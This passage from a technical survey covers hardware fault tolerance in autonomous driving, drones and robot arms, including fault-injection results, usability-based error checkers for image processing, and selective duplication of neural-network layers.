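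The critical faults were also concentrated in a few variables: 24% were in the throttle, 18% in the input to the controller that smooths the commands, and 15% in the obstacle's class after sensor fusion. The search never selected the obstacle's class as reported by the camera alone, so misclassifying a pedestrian was dangerous after fusion but not before it.

These results are compatible with the 2,400 harmless faults. The hazards amount to about one in 640 of all combinations in the three drives, so a random sample of 400 would more likely than not contain none. The true share may be higher, since the researchers simulated only the faults that the search had listed. But this share isn't the rate at which real hardware faults cause accidents, because the search set variables to extreme values, and a random bit flip may seldom produce such a value in the right variable at the right moment.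 The two experiments also used different driving software. The search shows that a single wrong value can cause an accident and helps locate such values, while random injection is better for estimating how often these accidents happen.

### Drones that lose their way

Two studies from 2021 examined how errors accumulate over a whole mission. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* began with a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal and avoid traps. Bit flips in a register affected one decision and barely reduced the success rate, because the agent could correct a wrong step later. Flips in memory affected every decision and did much more harm. Even a brief fault would matter next to a trap, where one wrong step would end the attempt.

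The same researchers then simulated a drone that had no destination and had to fly as far as possible without colliding. Transient faults in the weights shortened the flights more than transient faults in the values the network computes along the way, because the network applies each weight across the whole image. Permanent faults in the computed values affected every action and ruined the task.

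Hsiao and colleagues tested a drone controlled by conventional software instead of a neural network. Their experiment therefore says little about how faults spread inside a network, but a good deal about the planners and controllers that receive a network's output. They flipped one bit per flight, in perception, planning or control:

| Environment | Success without a fault | Success with one flip | Longest delay in a successful flight |
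|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100% | 91.7% | 73.8% |
| Farm (no obstacles) | 100% | 97.3% | 74.2% |
| Sparse obstacles | 95% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| Dense obstacles | 85% | 75.3% | 93.3% |

Each row compares 100 fault-free flights with 300 faulty ones, so the differences are uncertain. For dense obstacles, the drop could plausibly be from 1 to 18 percentage points. The order of the environments still makes sense, because a drone that leaves its path has many more ways to reach its destination over an open farm than among obstacles.

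A single flip did more harm here than in DriveAV, probably in part because some of the drone's outputs stay in effect longer. A steering command is soon out of date, but the drone keeps flying towards a wrong waypoint until it meets an obstacle or makes a new plan. In two flights that Hsiao and colleagues trace, such detours added 21.9% and 24.5% to the flight time. Both flights count as successes because the drones arrived, but both would have failed if the battery had allowed only 20% more flying time.

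### Faults that last for the whole drive

When a bit flips in a weight, the next output no longer gives its usual protection against a wrong one. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this case with two driving programs. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research program that drives on its own, and its network outputs five points for the car to follow. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance program for more than 250 car models, and hands control back to the driver when its checks detect a problem.

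The researchers flipped two bits of one weight before each simulated drive and left the error in place. They chose the weight either at random or from the 50 that contributed most to the network's accuracy, by an estimate based on the weight's value and gradient. They counted a hazard when the car drove well out of its lane or, in OpenPilot's case, too close to the car ahead:

| Program and fault | Crossed a lane line | Hazard | Accident | Driver took over |
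|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, no fault | 1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| LBC, random weight | 6% | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
| LBC, top 50 weights | 14% | 14% | 14% | – |
| OpenPilot, no fault | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot, random weight | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot, top 50 weights | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

In LBC, hazards began within one to two seconds, and all of them ended in accidents. Once the fault was bad enough to push the car out of its lane, each new output pushed it further. Corrupting part of an output can be enough to cause an accident. In one run, only one of the five points was wrong, and the car took a left turn too wide and hit a wall.

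OpenPilot's low accident rate depends on the driver. With a random fault, the program gave up control in about a fifth of the drives, usually because its planner could find no workable path. Of all the drives with a random fault, 99.9% succeeded if the task is to avoid accidents with an attentive person at the wheel, but more than a fifth failed if the task is to drive without help. The checks also helped less against the more dangerous faults. When the faults were in important weights rather than random ones, hazards rose from 2.6% to 22.7%, while takeovers fell from 21.4% to 18.3%.

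*Aspis*, by Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, uses LBC to test a protection method of the same name, which applies triple redundancy to the most important weights. On a straight road, the car crashed in 5.8% of runs with a fault in a random weight and in 12% with a fault in an important one. Clipping unusually large values inside the network reduced the 12% to 0.4%, and protecting 1% of the weights with Aspis reduced it to zero.

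The zero crash rate with Aspis is less impressive than it looks, because the faults were in the weights that Aspis protects. The paper does not report a crash rate for random faults with protection. The test also used a straight road, which left part of the network idle. LBC has separate final layers for turning left, turning right, going straight and following a lane, so a fault in the left-turn layer has no effect until the car turns left.

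Their tests on image classifiers suggest that the control loop does little to mask persistent faults. In three common classifiers, 2% to 5.3% of random weight faults made nearly all the answers wrong. At least as large a share crashed LBC. The networks and tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but if the driving system masked most persistent faults, a smaller share should have crashed it.

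### The same number of errors, spread out or in a row

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) separated the duration of errors from their number. They simulated a car that has to cross a one-way street through a gap between five other cars. They altered the information the controller received about the other cars rather than corrupting a chip. The errors hid a car or a whole region, added a car that did not exist, shifted the cars' positions or delayed the information. They compared 9,661 runs with these errors to 8,695 without them.

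In half of the conditions, the program applied the error at random in each 14.5-millisecond cycle, with a probability between 1% and 50%. In the other half, it used the same probabilities only once per run, either applying the error throughout or leaving it out. On average, the error was present about 18% of the time in both halves, so they would score the same on a count of wrong outputs. But the odds of a collision were 2.34 times normal with scattered errors and 3.86 times normal with lasting ones.

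The second figure understates the danger of a lasting error because it includes runs in which the program left the error out. Without any error, the chance of a collision was about 1%. If the runs that left the error out had the same chance, roughly 15% to 20% of the runs with a lasting error ended in a collision.

The size of an error did not reliably predict its effect. Rotating the camera's view 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating it 25° to the left made no detectable difference. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. At their top speed of 54 km/h, the crossing cars travel about 4 metres in 0.29 seconds and 9 metres in 0.58 seconds.

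Hiding or inventing the first car in the row raised the odds about sixfold. Doing the same with the third car reduced them to a quarter of normal, perhaps because the controller then chose a different gap. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to the layout of this one intersection, and their controller was deliberately simple, so the figures would change on another road.

They also report that the errors reduced the average distance between the cars from 8.62 metres to 7.02, but the errors cannot explain this drop. In the half with lasting errors, the average distance fell by 1.73 metres, although only about 18% of the runs contained an error. The distance in the runs with an error would have had to fall by an average of 9.5 metres, which is more than the whole distance. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable,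 since the odds of a collision returned to about normal when errors were rare.

### Robot arms in 2026

More recent experiments test vision-language-action models, the kind of robot policy in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 300 random bit flips in the weights of one such model were harmless in simulated tasks, but three flips chosen for their effect reduced its success rate from 88% to 0% in 50 attempts. Disabling models that refine each movement in several steps took about 100 to 300 selected flips.

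Like the search in Apollo, an attacker's choice of bits shows that a long series of harmless random faults cannot rule out a few disastrous ones. It does not show how often a stray particle would hit the same bits. The researchers also found that the size of the change in a model's output, measured without letting the robot move, did not predict whether the robot would fail.

*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) examines how long a robot can go wrong and still recover. The faults were in the arm, not the chip. The researchers locked a joint, let the robot continue for a set number of steps, and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed its task afterwards, even though everything was working again. By then, the arm was far from the positions it normally passes through, and correct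 computation no longer reliably brought it back.

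## Checking usability while the system runs

A closed-loop test shows whether an error mattered only after the car has crashed or the robot has finished. A running system has to decide earlier whether to keep a corrupted result or recompute it. The checker that Biasielli and colleagues built for satellite photos makes this decision after each step of the program.

The checker makes a false acceptance when it keeps a result that leads to an unusable output, and a false rejection when it discards a result that would have been usable. A false rejection only wastes time. A false acceptance gives the user a bad image, which is tolerable here because the method is meant for non-critical tasks.

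### A pixel count followed by a small network

The scheme starts from duplication with comparison (DWC) and changes what happens after a mismatch:

1. The processor runs the step twice on the same input.
2. A difference evaluator compares the two results and calculates the share of pixels that differ.
3. If this share is no higher than a threshold, α, the program keeps the result and continues.
4. If it is higher, a small neural network predicts whether the program's final output will be usable.
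5. The program recomputes only if the network predicts an unusable output.

The network receives the original photograph and the difference between the two results. The difference shows where the error is and how large, and the photograph shows what is there. A black patch may be harmless to a program that looks for buildings if it covers a lake, but not if it covers a housing estate. For the building program, the checker first shrinks both images to a fifteenth of their width and height, which makes the network much faster.

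Setting α to 0% and removing the network gives ordinary DWC. The 2019 version of the scheme also set α to 0% but included a network, which it called whenever even one pixel differed.

### Training on simulated errors

The network has to judge an intermediate result by its effect on the final output, which later steps may repair or make worse. Its training examples therefore have to follow each error to the end of the program. For each step it protects, the training algorithm does the following:

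1. Run the program on a photograph up to and including that step.
2. Corrupt the step's result with a randomly chosen error.
3. Run the remaining steps on the corrupted result.
4. Run the whole program on the same photograph without an error.
5. Let the usability oracle compare the two final outputs and label the example usable or unusable.
6. Store the photograph, the correct and corrupted intermediate results, and the label.

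To make the errors realistic, the researchers first injected faults into the running program and sorted the damage by hand into four patterns: a shifted part of the image, a black area, black spots, and a constant change in brightness. They then applied ten such errors to each of 1,000 aerial photographs, which gave 10,000 training examples per step. The test photographs came from different cities but had the same four kinds of damage.

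An ordinary training loss would treat both kinds of mistake alike. Biasielli and colleagues used a weighted version of the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [*w*₁ × *y* × ln *p* + *w*₀ × (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 for a usable example and 0 for an unusable one, *p* is the network's estimate of the probability that it is usable, and *w*₀ is larger than *w*₁. Suppose the network gives *p* = 0.8. If the example is usable, the penalty is 0.22 × *w*₁. If it is unusable, the penalty is 1.61 × *w*₀, so raising *w*₀ makes overconfident acceptance more expensive.

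The ratio *k* = *w*₀/*w*₁ sets how high a chance of being unusable a result can have and still be kept. If the network has learned the weighted probabilities exactly and keeps results with *p* above 0.5, it keeps only those whose true chance of being unusable is below 1/(1 + *k*). For *k* = 9, the limit is 10%, as in the earlier satellite photo example.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold α has to be low enough to stop harmful errors and high enough to spare the network unnecessary work. To choose it, Biasielli and colleagues tried whole percentages from 0 to 10 with the pixel count alone, so that every result above the threshold counted as discarded. For the slowest of the building program's four steps, 10,000 corrupted results gave these shares:

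| α | Unusable, discarded | Usable, kept | Usable, discarded | Unusable, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.46% | 0% | 45.54% | 0% |
| 1% | 54.46% | 34.81% | 10.73% | 0% |
| 7% | 54.46% | 39.30% | 6.24% | 0% |
| 8% | 54.45% | 39.81% | 5.73% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 54.41% | 40.74% | 4.80% | 0.05% |

With a threshold of 0%, DWC discards every usable result. Ignoring differences in up to 1% of the pixels keeps three quarters of them. The researchers chose 7%, the highest threshold without a false acceptance, and set the thresholds for the other three steps to 1% or 2% in the same way. Finding no false acceptance among 5,446 unusable results makes a rate above about one in 1,800 unlikely, but doesn't rule out false acceptances.

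In the complete checker, the network examines the 60.7% of results above the 7% threshold, most of which are unusable. At this step, it reduced false rejections from 6.24% to 4.72% but introduced false acceptances of 0.10%. The simple pixel count therefore provides nearly all of the checker's benefit here.

The network helped more in 2019, when Biasielli and colleagues used a different oracle to compare it with plain pixel counts over the whole program. It kept 47.53% of corrupted images as usable and falsely accepted 0.58%. A 5% pixel count kept 37.50% with no false acceptances. A 10% count kept 39.95% and falsely accepted 1.20%, which was worse than the network on both measures.

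### Savings in two applications

Biasielli and colleagues tested the finished checker on the building program and on a neural network that classifies patches of land as barren, trees, grassland or other. The oracle for buildings required 85% overlap between the boxes. The oracle for land added up the absolute changes in the four class probabilities and accepted a total below 0.05. This is stricter than matching labels. If "trees" falls from 0.90 to 0.87 and "grassland" rises from 0.05 to 0.08, the total is 0.06 and the output counts as unusable, even though the patch is still labelled "trees".

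| | Buildings | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable, discarded | 50.2% | 13.1% |
| Usable, kept | 41.0% | 74.9% |
| Usable, discarded (false rejection) | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Unusable, kept (false acceptance) | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Time with DWC | 733.60 ms | 197.94 ms |
| Time with the checker | 624.33 ms | 129.20 ms |
| Time saved | 14.89% | 34.72% |

No threshold above 0% was safe for the land program, so its network had to check every mismatch. The land program still saved more time because far more of its corrupted outputs were usable.

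The false acceptance rates of 0.3% for buildings and 1.6% for land are shares of all corrupted images. Among unusable images alone, the rates are 0.6% and 11%. The land checker's decisions were right for 88% of corrupted images, while a rule that kept every image would have been right for 85%. The checker's main advantage over that rule is that it rejects most of the unusable images.

The time savings need a similar correction. The published times are all for runs with a fault, and they match one pass through the program, plus a repeat of the whole program when the checker rejects a result. For the land program, the steps take 98.9 ms and the comparisons take 0.14 ms, so a pass and a repeat take 2 × 98.9 + 0.14 = 197.94 ms, which is the time given for DWC. This leaves out the second copy, which also takes time on the single-core processor used in the tests. Adding it to both schemes reduces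 the savings to about 10% for buildings and 23% for land.

The saving also depends on how many steps are assumed to be repeated. In 2019, the published times for the building program allowed for repeating only the corrupted step, and the average saving was 6.35%. The later times allow for repeating all four steps, so each avoided repeat saves more time. Part of the apparent improvement from 6% to 15% therefore comes from this change in accounting. Removing the network's least useful connections also produced a real improvement, cutting its running time by 69% to 88% and raising the saving from about 8% to 15%.

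### When the network pays for itself

Calling the network is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it uses. Let *C* be the average time it adds per corrupted result, *q* the share of corrupted results that it rescues from recomputation, and *T* the time a recomputation takes. The network pays for itself if

*q* × *T* > *C*.

At the slowest step of the building program, the complete checker takes 10.29 ms on average and the pixel count alone takes 4.7 ms, so *C* is about 5.6 ms. The network prevents the rejection of about 1.5% of the corrupted results. If a rejection means repeating only this step, which takes 185 ms, the network saves an average of 2.8 ms per corrupted result, half the time it takes to run. If a rejection means repeating the whole program, which takes 348 ms, the network saves 5.2 ms, about as much time as it takes to run.

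The thresholding step takes only 32 ms, but its network adds 13 ms. To make up for that added time, the network has to avoid a repeat for 41% of corrupted results if the program repeats just this step, or 4% if it repeats everything. Adding a network to a short step is therefore seldom worthwhile unless an error there forces a long repeat. For such steps, Biasielli and colleagues let the designer use the pixel count without a network.

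Even a perfect checker of this kind can save at most a third of the computing time of a faulty run under DWC. Such a run takes three passes, counting both copies and the repeat, and the checker can only avoid the repeat. It saves nothing on runs without a fault, so larger savings require a second copy that takes less computation.

### A smaller copy, or none

Biasielli, Cassano and Miele, in *An Approximation-based Fault Detection Scheme for Image Processing Applications*, replaced the second copy of the building program with a version that works on an image a fifth as wide and high. The smaller version's results are too coarse to use, but they show roughly what the full-size result should look like. The network then has to distinguish differences caused by the lower resolution from those caused by a fault.

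A fault could also occur in the small copy and make a correct full-size result look wrong, so the processor runs each small step twice. If the two small results disagree, the checker treats the small copy as faulty and keeps the full-size result, since the scheme allows for only one fault at a time.

All four steps together take 347 ms at full size. The small copies take about 14 ms, or 27 ms when run twice, and the four checkers add 23 ms. The checker now also rejects 5.3% of images when no fault has occurred, and repeating those adds 18 ms per image, averaged over all images. The total added time is about 70 ms, compared with 347 ms for a full second copy.

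The scheme took about 34% less time than DWC without a fault and 27% less with one. It falsely accepted 0.9% of corrupted images, three times the rate with an exact copy. The two time savings are hard to compare because the study reports that the earlier checker took 653 ms without a fault and 624 ms with one. A fault cannot make the same program faster, so time must have been measured differently in the two tests.

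If the checker rejects a result when no fault has occurred, repeating the step gives the same correct result, which the checker would reject again, and the program would never finish. Biasielli and colleagues avoid this by skipping the check after a repeat.

A later version, in *Approximation-Based Fault Tolerance in Image Processing Applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022), saved more than 30% of the time on average in two case studies and misclassified less than 4% of the unusable images. The same idea works for neural networks. DeepDyve (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) pairs the main network with a far simpler one.

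Some programs can be checked for faults without running a second copy. In *Lightweight Fault Detection and Management for Image Restoration*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues protected an algorithm that sharpens a blurred photograph over 100 rounds. Each round normally changes the image less than the one before, so a sudden larger change indicates a fault. The program then runs three more rounds and uses a network to assess from the results whether the error is fading. A large shift in part of the image at round 8 had almost disappeared by the end, while a similar shift at round 90 left the image unusable.

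This check found every fault in the test set and raised no alarm on 1,500 fault-free images. Compared with DWC, it reduced the running time from 73 to 38 seconds without a fault (48%) and from 109.5 to 50.5 seconds with one (54%). The earlier smart checker took as long as DWC without a fault and 88.8 seconds with one.

The network falsely accepted 1.08% of the corrupted images and falsely rejected 28.79%, or nearly four in ten of the usable ones. The method cannot check the first round or the last three, and it misses corruption in the stored blurred image, which every round reads, so these need other protection. Bolchini and colleagues leave the judging network unprotected because it runs only after a fault, and they assume that a second fault will not follow in the same run.

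### Estimating image quality

All these networks need examples labelled usable or unusable, so someone has to write an oracle first. In *Fault Impact Estimation for Lightweight Fault Detection in Image Filtering*, Bolchini, Boracchi and colleagues avoided this by estimating how much a fault had changed the image's appearance. Their main measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones.

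Their examples show that counting changed pixels can mislead. In one damaged image, 61% of the pixels had changed, and a program that used the image classified 24.5% of the pixels differently. In another, 66% of the pixels had changed, but only 9.7% of the classifications changed. The SSIM ranked the two images correctly, at 0.70 for the first and 0.84 for the second.

Calculating the SSIM directly requires the fault-free image, and the calculation is slow. The method therefore estimates it:

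1. Run the normal filter, which computes each new pixel from an 11 × 11 block of its neighbours.
2. Run a cheaper filter that uses a smaller block, such as 5 × 5.
3. Subtract one result from the other and record the share of pixels whose difference exceeds each of 38 cut-offs.
4. Let a small network estimate the SSIM from these 38 shares.
5. Discard the image if the estimate is below a threshold.

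The version that needs the least computation uses the unprocessed input as the "smaller filter", so it has no second computation. On one processor it took 178 ms, 44% less than the 319 ms for DWC. Between 94.6% and 96.7% of the discarded images were bad enough to discard, and the method found 88.2% to 97.8% of all such images.

These percentages measure how well the network estimates the SSIM, because "bad enough" meant that the true SSIM was below the threshold. They don't measure whether the threshold matches what a user needs. Bolchini and colleagues tested the link between SSIM and usability with a program that sorts pixels into natural and man-made, and found that the SSIM separated usable from unusable images well. An engineer with a different program would have to repeat the test.

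### Checks for neural networks

Similar checks exist for the arithmetic inside language models, which is mostly matrix multiplication. A checksum can test a product without repeating the multiplication. If *Y* = *W* × *X*, then adding up the rows of *W* and multiplying the resulting row by *X* must give the column sums of *Y*, so a mismatch shows that there is an error and how large it is.

*ReaLM* (2025) uses such checksums but ignores errors that are too small or too few to matter. It sets an acceptable loss of task performance and measures which combinations of error size and frequency cause a larger loss. During operation, the system counts only errors above a size limit and recomputes when it detects one of these harmful combinations. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a circuit for the same strategy, with an extra column of processing elements and a row of adders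 for the checksums, and a unit that gathers the error statistics.

This check takes much less computation than judging a finished text, but it relies on average performance. An error small enough to be harmless on average could still change a number that the rest of a calculation depends on.

Checksums and duplicate runs miss some faults in stored weights. If both copies read the same corrupted weight, they produce the same wrong answer. In *ESupNNet*, Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) instead trained a small supervising network to look for unusual patterns in a classifier's scores. In one example, a flipped bit made the classifier read a handwritten 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for "6" is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest.

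The supervising network detected single errors with over 90% accuracy across five image classifiers, without a second copy of the classifier or any change to it. It checks only whether the label is right, so it would flag a cab mistaken for a bus even if the user could tolerate that error. Its training data include only images that the fault-free classifier gets right, so it cannot learn from them how to treat the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which in most systems are far more common than hardware faults.

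### Mistakes learned from the oracle and from familiar images

A trained checker can be no better than its labels. If a fault erases a garden shed from a picture full of warehouses, the boxes may still overlap by more than 85%, and the oracle labels the output usable. The network then learns to keep such images, and the test counts this as a success because the same oracle labels the test set. The total share of unusable images that the checker keeps can therefore be as high as

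measured false acceptances + unusable images that the oracle labels usable.

If the oracle wrongly approves 2% of corrupted images, the building checker's rate could be 2.3% instead of 0.3%.

Real faults may also look different from the simulated ones. Bolchini and colleagues tested their quality estimator on about 5,000 images corrupted by injecting faults into the running filter. The version with the 5 × 5 filter still found 94% to 96% of the bad images. But when it misjudged an image, its SSIM estimate was wrong by an average of 0.24 to 0.39, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for simulated errors. The images came from only five photographs, so the test shows little about how the estimator performs across different scenes.

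A change in the photographs can reduce the estimator's accuracy more than a new kind of fault can. The researchers trained the estimator on images with 0.3 metres per pixel, then used it on images with 1.19 metres per pixel. In the version without a second computation, the average error on fault-free images rose to 0.136, whereas an estimator trained for that resolution would have had an error of 0.004. The true SSIM of a fault-free image is 1, so the average estimate was 0.864. With a threshold of 0.871, one of those tested for this version, the system would have rejected a typical fault-free image.

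Recalculating the 38 cut-offs from a few dozen fault-free images at the new resolution reduced the error to 0.006 without retraining the network. This helped less on corrupted images, where the error fell from 0.093 to 0.032, still more than twice that of an estimator trained for the new resolution. Moving to sharper images instead caused almost no loss of accuracy, even without an adjustment.

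## Using usability to decide which layers to protect

Designers can save time on every run, with or without a fault, by deciding before deployment which layers to duplicate. To choose well, they need to know how often a fault in each layer ruins the network's output, which depends on what they count as ruined.

### The layer vulnerability factor

Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, introduced a measure for this purpose, the layer vulnerability factor (LVF):

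LVF = silent data corruptions ÷ faults injected in the layer.

If 1,000 faults in a layer lead to 120 wrong outputs, the layer's LVF is 0.12. LVF resembles the architectural vulnerability factor but describes part of the program instead of part of the chip.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also graded the wrong outputs of their pedestrian detectors by impact. An error had no impact if precision and recall both stayed at 100%. It had a minor impact if the detector still found every pedestrian and at least 90% of its boxes were right, and a major impact otherwise. They were stricter about missed pedestrians because a false detection usually causes only a needless stop. When they chose which layers of a YOLO detector to duplicate, they counted only errors with a minor or major impact, so their choice was already close to one based on usability.

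One test of selective protection used HOG, an older pedestrian detector that works in five steps and has no neural network. Two of the steps took 58% of the running time but rarely caused serious errors, so both were left unprotected. On a chip with error-correcting memory, protecting the other three added 11.8% to the running time, compared with about 150% for duplicating everything. The protection caught more than 80% of the errors with a major impact. Most of the errors from the unprotected steps had no impact, so counting every wrong output would have understated how well the scheme worked.

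In *Selective Hardening*, Bolchini and colleagues changed the definition itself:

usability-based LVF = unusable outputs ÷ faults injected in the layer.

The paper uses a 5° limit for steering networks and a label rule for classifiers to define what counts as unusable. A designer can replace this usability rule without changing the rest of the method. *A methodology for the reliability analysis and the efficient hardening* (Nazzari, 2022), the thesis behind the paper, describes the method in more detail.

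### From single operations to the whole network

To count unusable outputs, Bolchini and colleagues used CLASSES, the error simulator from their YOLO study. It combines slow, realistic fault injection on small pieces of the network with fast simulation of the whole:

1. List the network's operations, such as convolutions and additions, and put each in a small test program with inputs taken from a real run.
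2. Flip single bits in the GPU's registers while the operation runs, and save every corrupted output.
3. Compare these outputs with the correct ones, and record how many values are wrong, by how much and where. Sort the results into recurring patterns and note how often each occurs.
4. Run the whole network up to the chosen operation, corrupt that operation's output with one of its patterns, and run the remaining layers.
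5. Let a usability oracle label the final output.

In one of YOLO's convolutions, about half of the corrupted outputs had a single wrong value, and nearly all the others fitted the row pattern, the same-position pattern or a combination of the two. Bolchini and colleagues left out irregular patterns, which made up about 6% of the cases on average, because no simple program could reproduce them.

A hybrid method gives a fairer comparison for the speed of CLASSES than fault injection into the whole detector. The hybrid uses the fault injector only for the affected operation and runs the rest of the network at full speed. It took 92 hours, about six times as long as CLASSES. On two small classifiers, CLASSES was 44 and 63 times faster than TensorFI, an error simulator that replaces the network's operations with slow versions that don't use the GPU.

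The 98.7% agreement between CLASSES and fault injection is less conclusive than it looks because Bolchini and colleagues tested the patterns on the same 360,000 faults from which they derived them. Their oracle also accepted any output that listed the right objects, even if the boxes were in the wrong place. The test therefore shows little about how well CLASSES reproduces shifted boxes, an error that could make a robot arm miss its object.

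### Calculating a network's robustness

Two numbers describe each layer. Let *s* be the chance that a fault during the layer's run corrupts the layer's output, which comes from fault injection. Let *u* be the share of those corrupted cases in which the network's final output is still usable, which comes from simulation. The layer's robustness is then

*R* = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *u*.

The first term covers faults that never reach the layer's output, and the second covers errors that reach it but leave the final output usable. The usability-based LVF is the remainder, *s* × (1 − *u*).

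A fault is more likely to hit a layer that runs for longer, so the network's robustness is an average weighted by running time:

*R*(network) = Σ *R*(*i*) × *t*(*i*) / *T*,

where *t*(*i*) is the running time of layer *i* and *T* is that of the whole network. A robustness of 0.90 means that one fault in ten makes the output unusable. It does not mean that one output in ten is unusable, because most runs have no fault.

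Bolchini and colleagues published the values for Comma.ai's steering network, which has three convolutions and two layers that add a constant to each value. The fourth column below applies the formula, with the published robustness as *u*:

| Layer | *s* | Published "robustness" | *R* by the formula | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 76.3 ms |
| Convolution 2 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 81.2 ms |
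| Convolution 3 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 85.2 ms |
| Addition 1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.16 ms |
| Addition 2 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.15 ms |

The last layer's published value of 0.08 fits *u*, since Bolchini and colleagues report that the network fails in 92% of the cases in which this layer's output is wrong. The published column cannot be *R*, because 53% of faults in this layer never corrupt its output, which puts its robustness at 0.53 or higher. The layer's robustness is 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.08, or about 0.57.

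The weighted average for the whole network is then about 0.90. Using the published column as *R* would give 0.76. Bolchini and colleagues report 84%, which differs from both results by more than rounding could explain. Without the time weights, the average is 0.85, which is close to their figure, but that may be a coincidence. Nazzari lists five additions in this network instead of two, but three more would barely change the weighted average unless they took far longer than the two in the table.

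The notation is also confusing because the paper uses the same symbol for the number of unusable outputs when it defines the LVF and for the number of usable outputs in the robustness formula. In a summary of the thesis, Nazzari explains that the formula needs the number of usable outputs. If it used the number of unusable ones, a layer in which every error made the output unusable would get a perfect score of 1.

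The values of *s* also need care because Bolchini and colleagues measure *s* once for each type of operation and reuse it for other networks, which is why all three convolutions have the same value. *Analyzing the Reliability of Alternative Convolution Implementations for Deep Learning Applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) later found that *s* for a convolution ranged from 24% to 55%, depending on the algorithm that computed it and on whether the fault hit one GPU thread or a group of 32. If *u* stayed the same, this range alone would put the steering network's robustness between about 0.94 and 0.87.

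The choice of convolution algorithm can also protect a network. In the classifier AlexNet, the chance that a fault in a convolution causes a wrong label is *s* times the share of corrupted cases that ended in a wrong label. For faults in a single thread, this chance is about 9% when the GPU computes convolutions as matrix multiplications and 42% when it uses Fourier transforms. For faults in 32 threads, it is 25% and 52%. A designer who can accept the running time of matrix multiplication may therefore need to duplicate fewer layers.

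### Duplicating some layers and not others

Selective duplication applies duplication with comparison only to chosen layers. If the two outputs differ, the GPU repeats just that layer. Bolchini and colleagues set the robustness of a duplicated layer to 1, which assumes that only one fault occurs and that the comparison catches it. Duplicating a layer adds that layer's running time plus the time for the comparison.

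For the steering network, using the robustness values from the formula and duplicating the most vulnerable layers first gives:

| Layers duplicated | Running time | Network robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243.0 ms | 0.896 |
| Addition 2 | 243.2 ms | 0.896 |
| Addition 2, convolution 3 | 328.7 ms | 0.937 |
| Addition 2, convolutions 2 and 3 | 410.2 ms | 0.974 |
| Addition 2, all convolutions | 486.9 ms | just under 1 |
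| All | 487.4 ms | 1 |

The last layer is by far the most vulnerable, but it runs so briefly that faults seldom hit it. Duplicating it raises the network's robustness by only 0.03 percentage points. Duplication is still worthwhile because it adds just 0.15 milliseconds.

A network with *n* layers has 2ⁿ possible choices of which layers to duplicate. PilotNet, the other steering network, has 16 layers that CLASSES can corrupt, which gives 65,536 choices. For most of these, another choice is faster and at least as robust. The remaining choices form a trade-off curve, known as a Pareto front. Bolchini and colleagues searched for this curve with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good choices to find better ones. A designer whose network must run within a time limit can then pick the most robust choice that meets it.

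Without duplication, the reported robustness was 96% for PilotNet, 84% for the Comma.ai network and 64% for Vgg11, which reads traffic signs. Nazzari reports about 93% for the fourth network, which classifies everyday pictures. Duplicating all of that network's layers takes about 1,200 milliseconds, but accepting a robustness of just over 98% cuts this by nearly 200 milliseconds.

Vgg11's low figure may have a remedy that takes less computation than duplication. When Nazzari corrupted its operations, nearly all of them led to outputs in which every class score was "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. A program can check for this at the end of the network in almost no time and, if it finds such an output, run the network again. This check would also fix a flaw in the usability rule. The function that picks the top label returns class 0 when no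 score is a number, so the rule accepts such an output whenever class 0 is the expected answer.

### Why a simple ranking works almost as well

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues avoided a search by ranking the layers. They divided the number of instructions in each layer, which represents the overhead of duplicating it, by the product of its running time and its LVF. The layers with the lowest results are the best candidates for duplication. For faults in the results of instructions, duplicating enough YOLO layers to catch 90% of the errors increased the running time by 57%, while catching 80% increased it by 45%.

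Bolchini and colleagues compared their search with a ranking by LVF alone. The ranking took about a second and the search almost a minute, but the ranked solutions were either on the trade-off curve or very close to it. The formulas explain why. Duplicating a layer raises the network's robustness by LVF × *t*/*T* and costs *t* + *c*, where *c* is the time for the comparison. The gain per millisecond is therefore

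(LVF / *T*) × *t* / (*t* + *c*).

If the comparison takes almost no time, the last fraction is close to 1, and protecting the layer with the highest LVF gives the most robustness per millisecond, however long that layer takes to run. The fraction matters more in Vgg11, which takes only about 6 milliseconds to run without protection. When every layer is duplicated, comparing the results after each layer makes the run almost 25% longer than comparing only the final output.

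Following a ranking can also leave part of a deadline unused. Suppose the steering network has to finish within 320 milliseconds. After the last addition, convolution 3 is next in the ranking, but it would bring the total to 328.7 milliseconds. A designer who stops before adding it is left with a robustness of 0.896. The search would find that convolution 1 still fits, bringing the total to 319.8 milliseconds and the robustness to 0.922.

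### How the usability rule changes the order

Consider a hypothetical detector that guides a robot arm and has two layers, A and B, which each run for 50 milliseconds. An engineer injects 1,000 faults into each:

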